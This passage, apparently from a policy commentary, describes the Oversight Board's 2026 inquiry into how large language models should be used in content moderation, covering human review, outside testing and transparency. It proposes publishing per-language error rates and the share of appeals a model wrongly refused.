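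In October the Oversight Board began an inquiry to produce guidance for the whole industry. According to its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Board wants evidence on how language models compare with classifiers and human reviewers, when a case should go to a person, and how outsiders can test the systems. It is also asking what companies should tell users about automated decisions and appeals.

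The Board has early, confidential access to Meta's new system, so it may be able to examine what Meta's 13% leaves out. But if the evidence stays confidential, other researchers won't be able to check the Board's conclusions. Without revealing how to evade the rules, the Board could publish error rates for each language, with the number of cases behind them, and the share of appeals that a model refused but an independent human reviewer would have granted.
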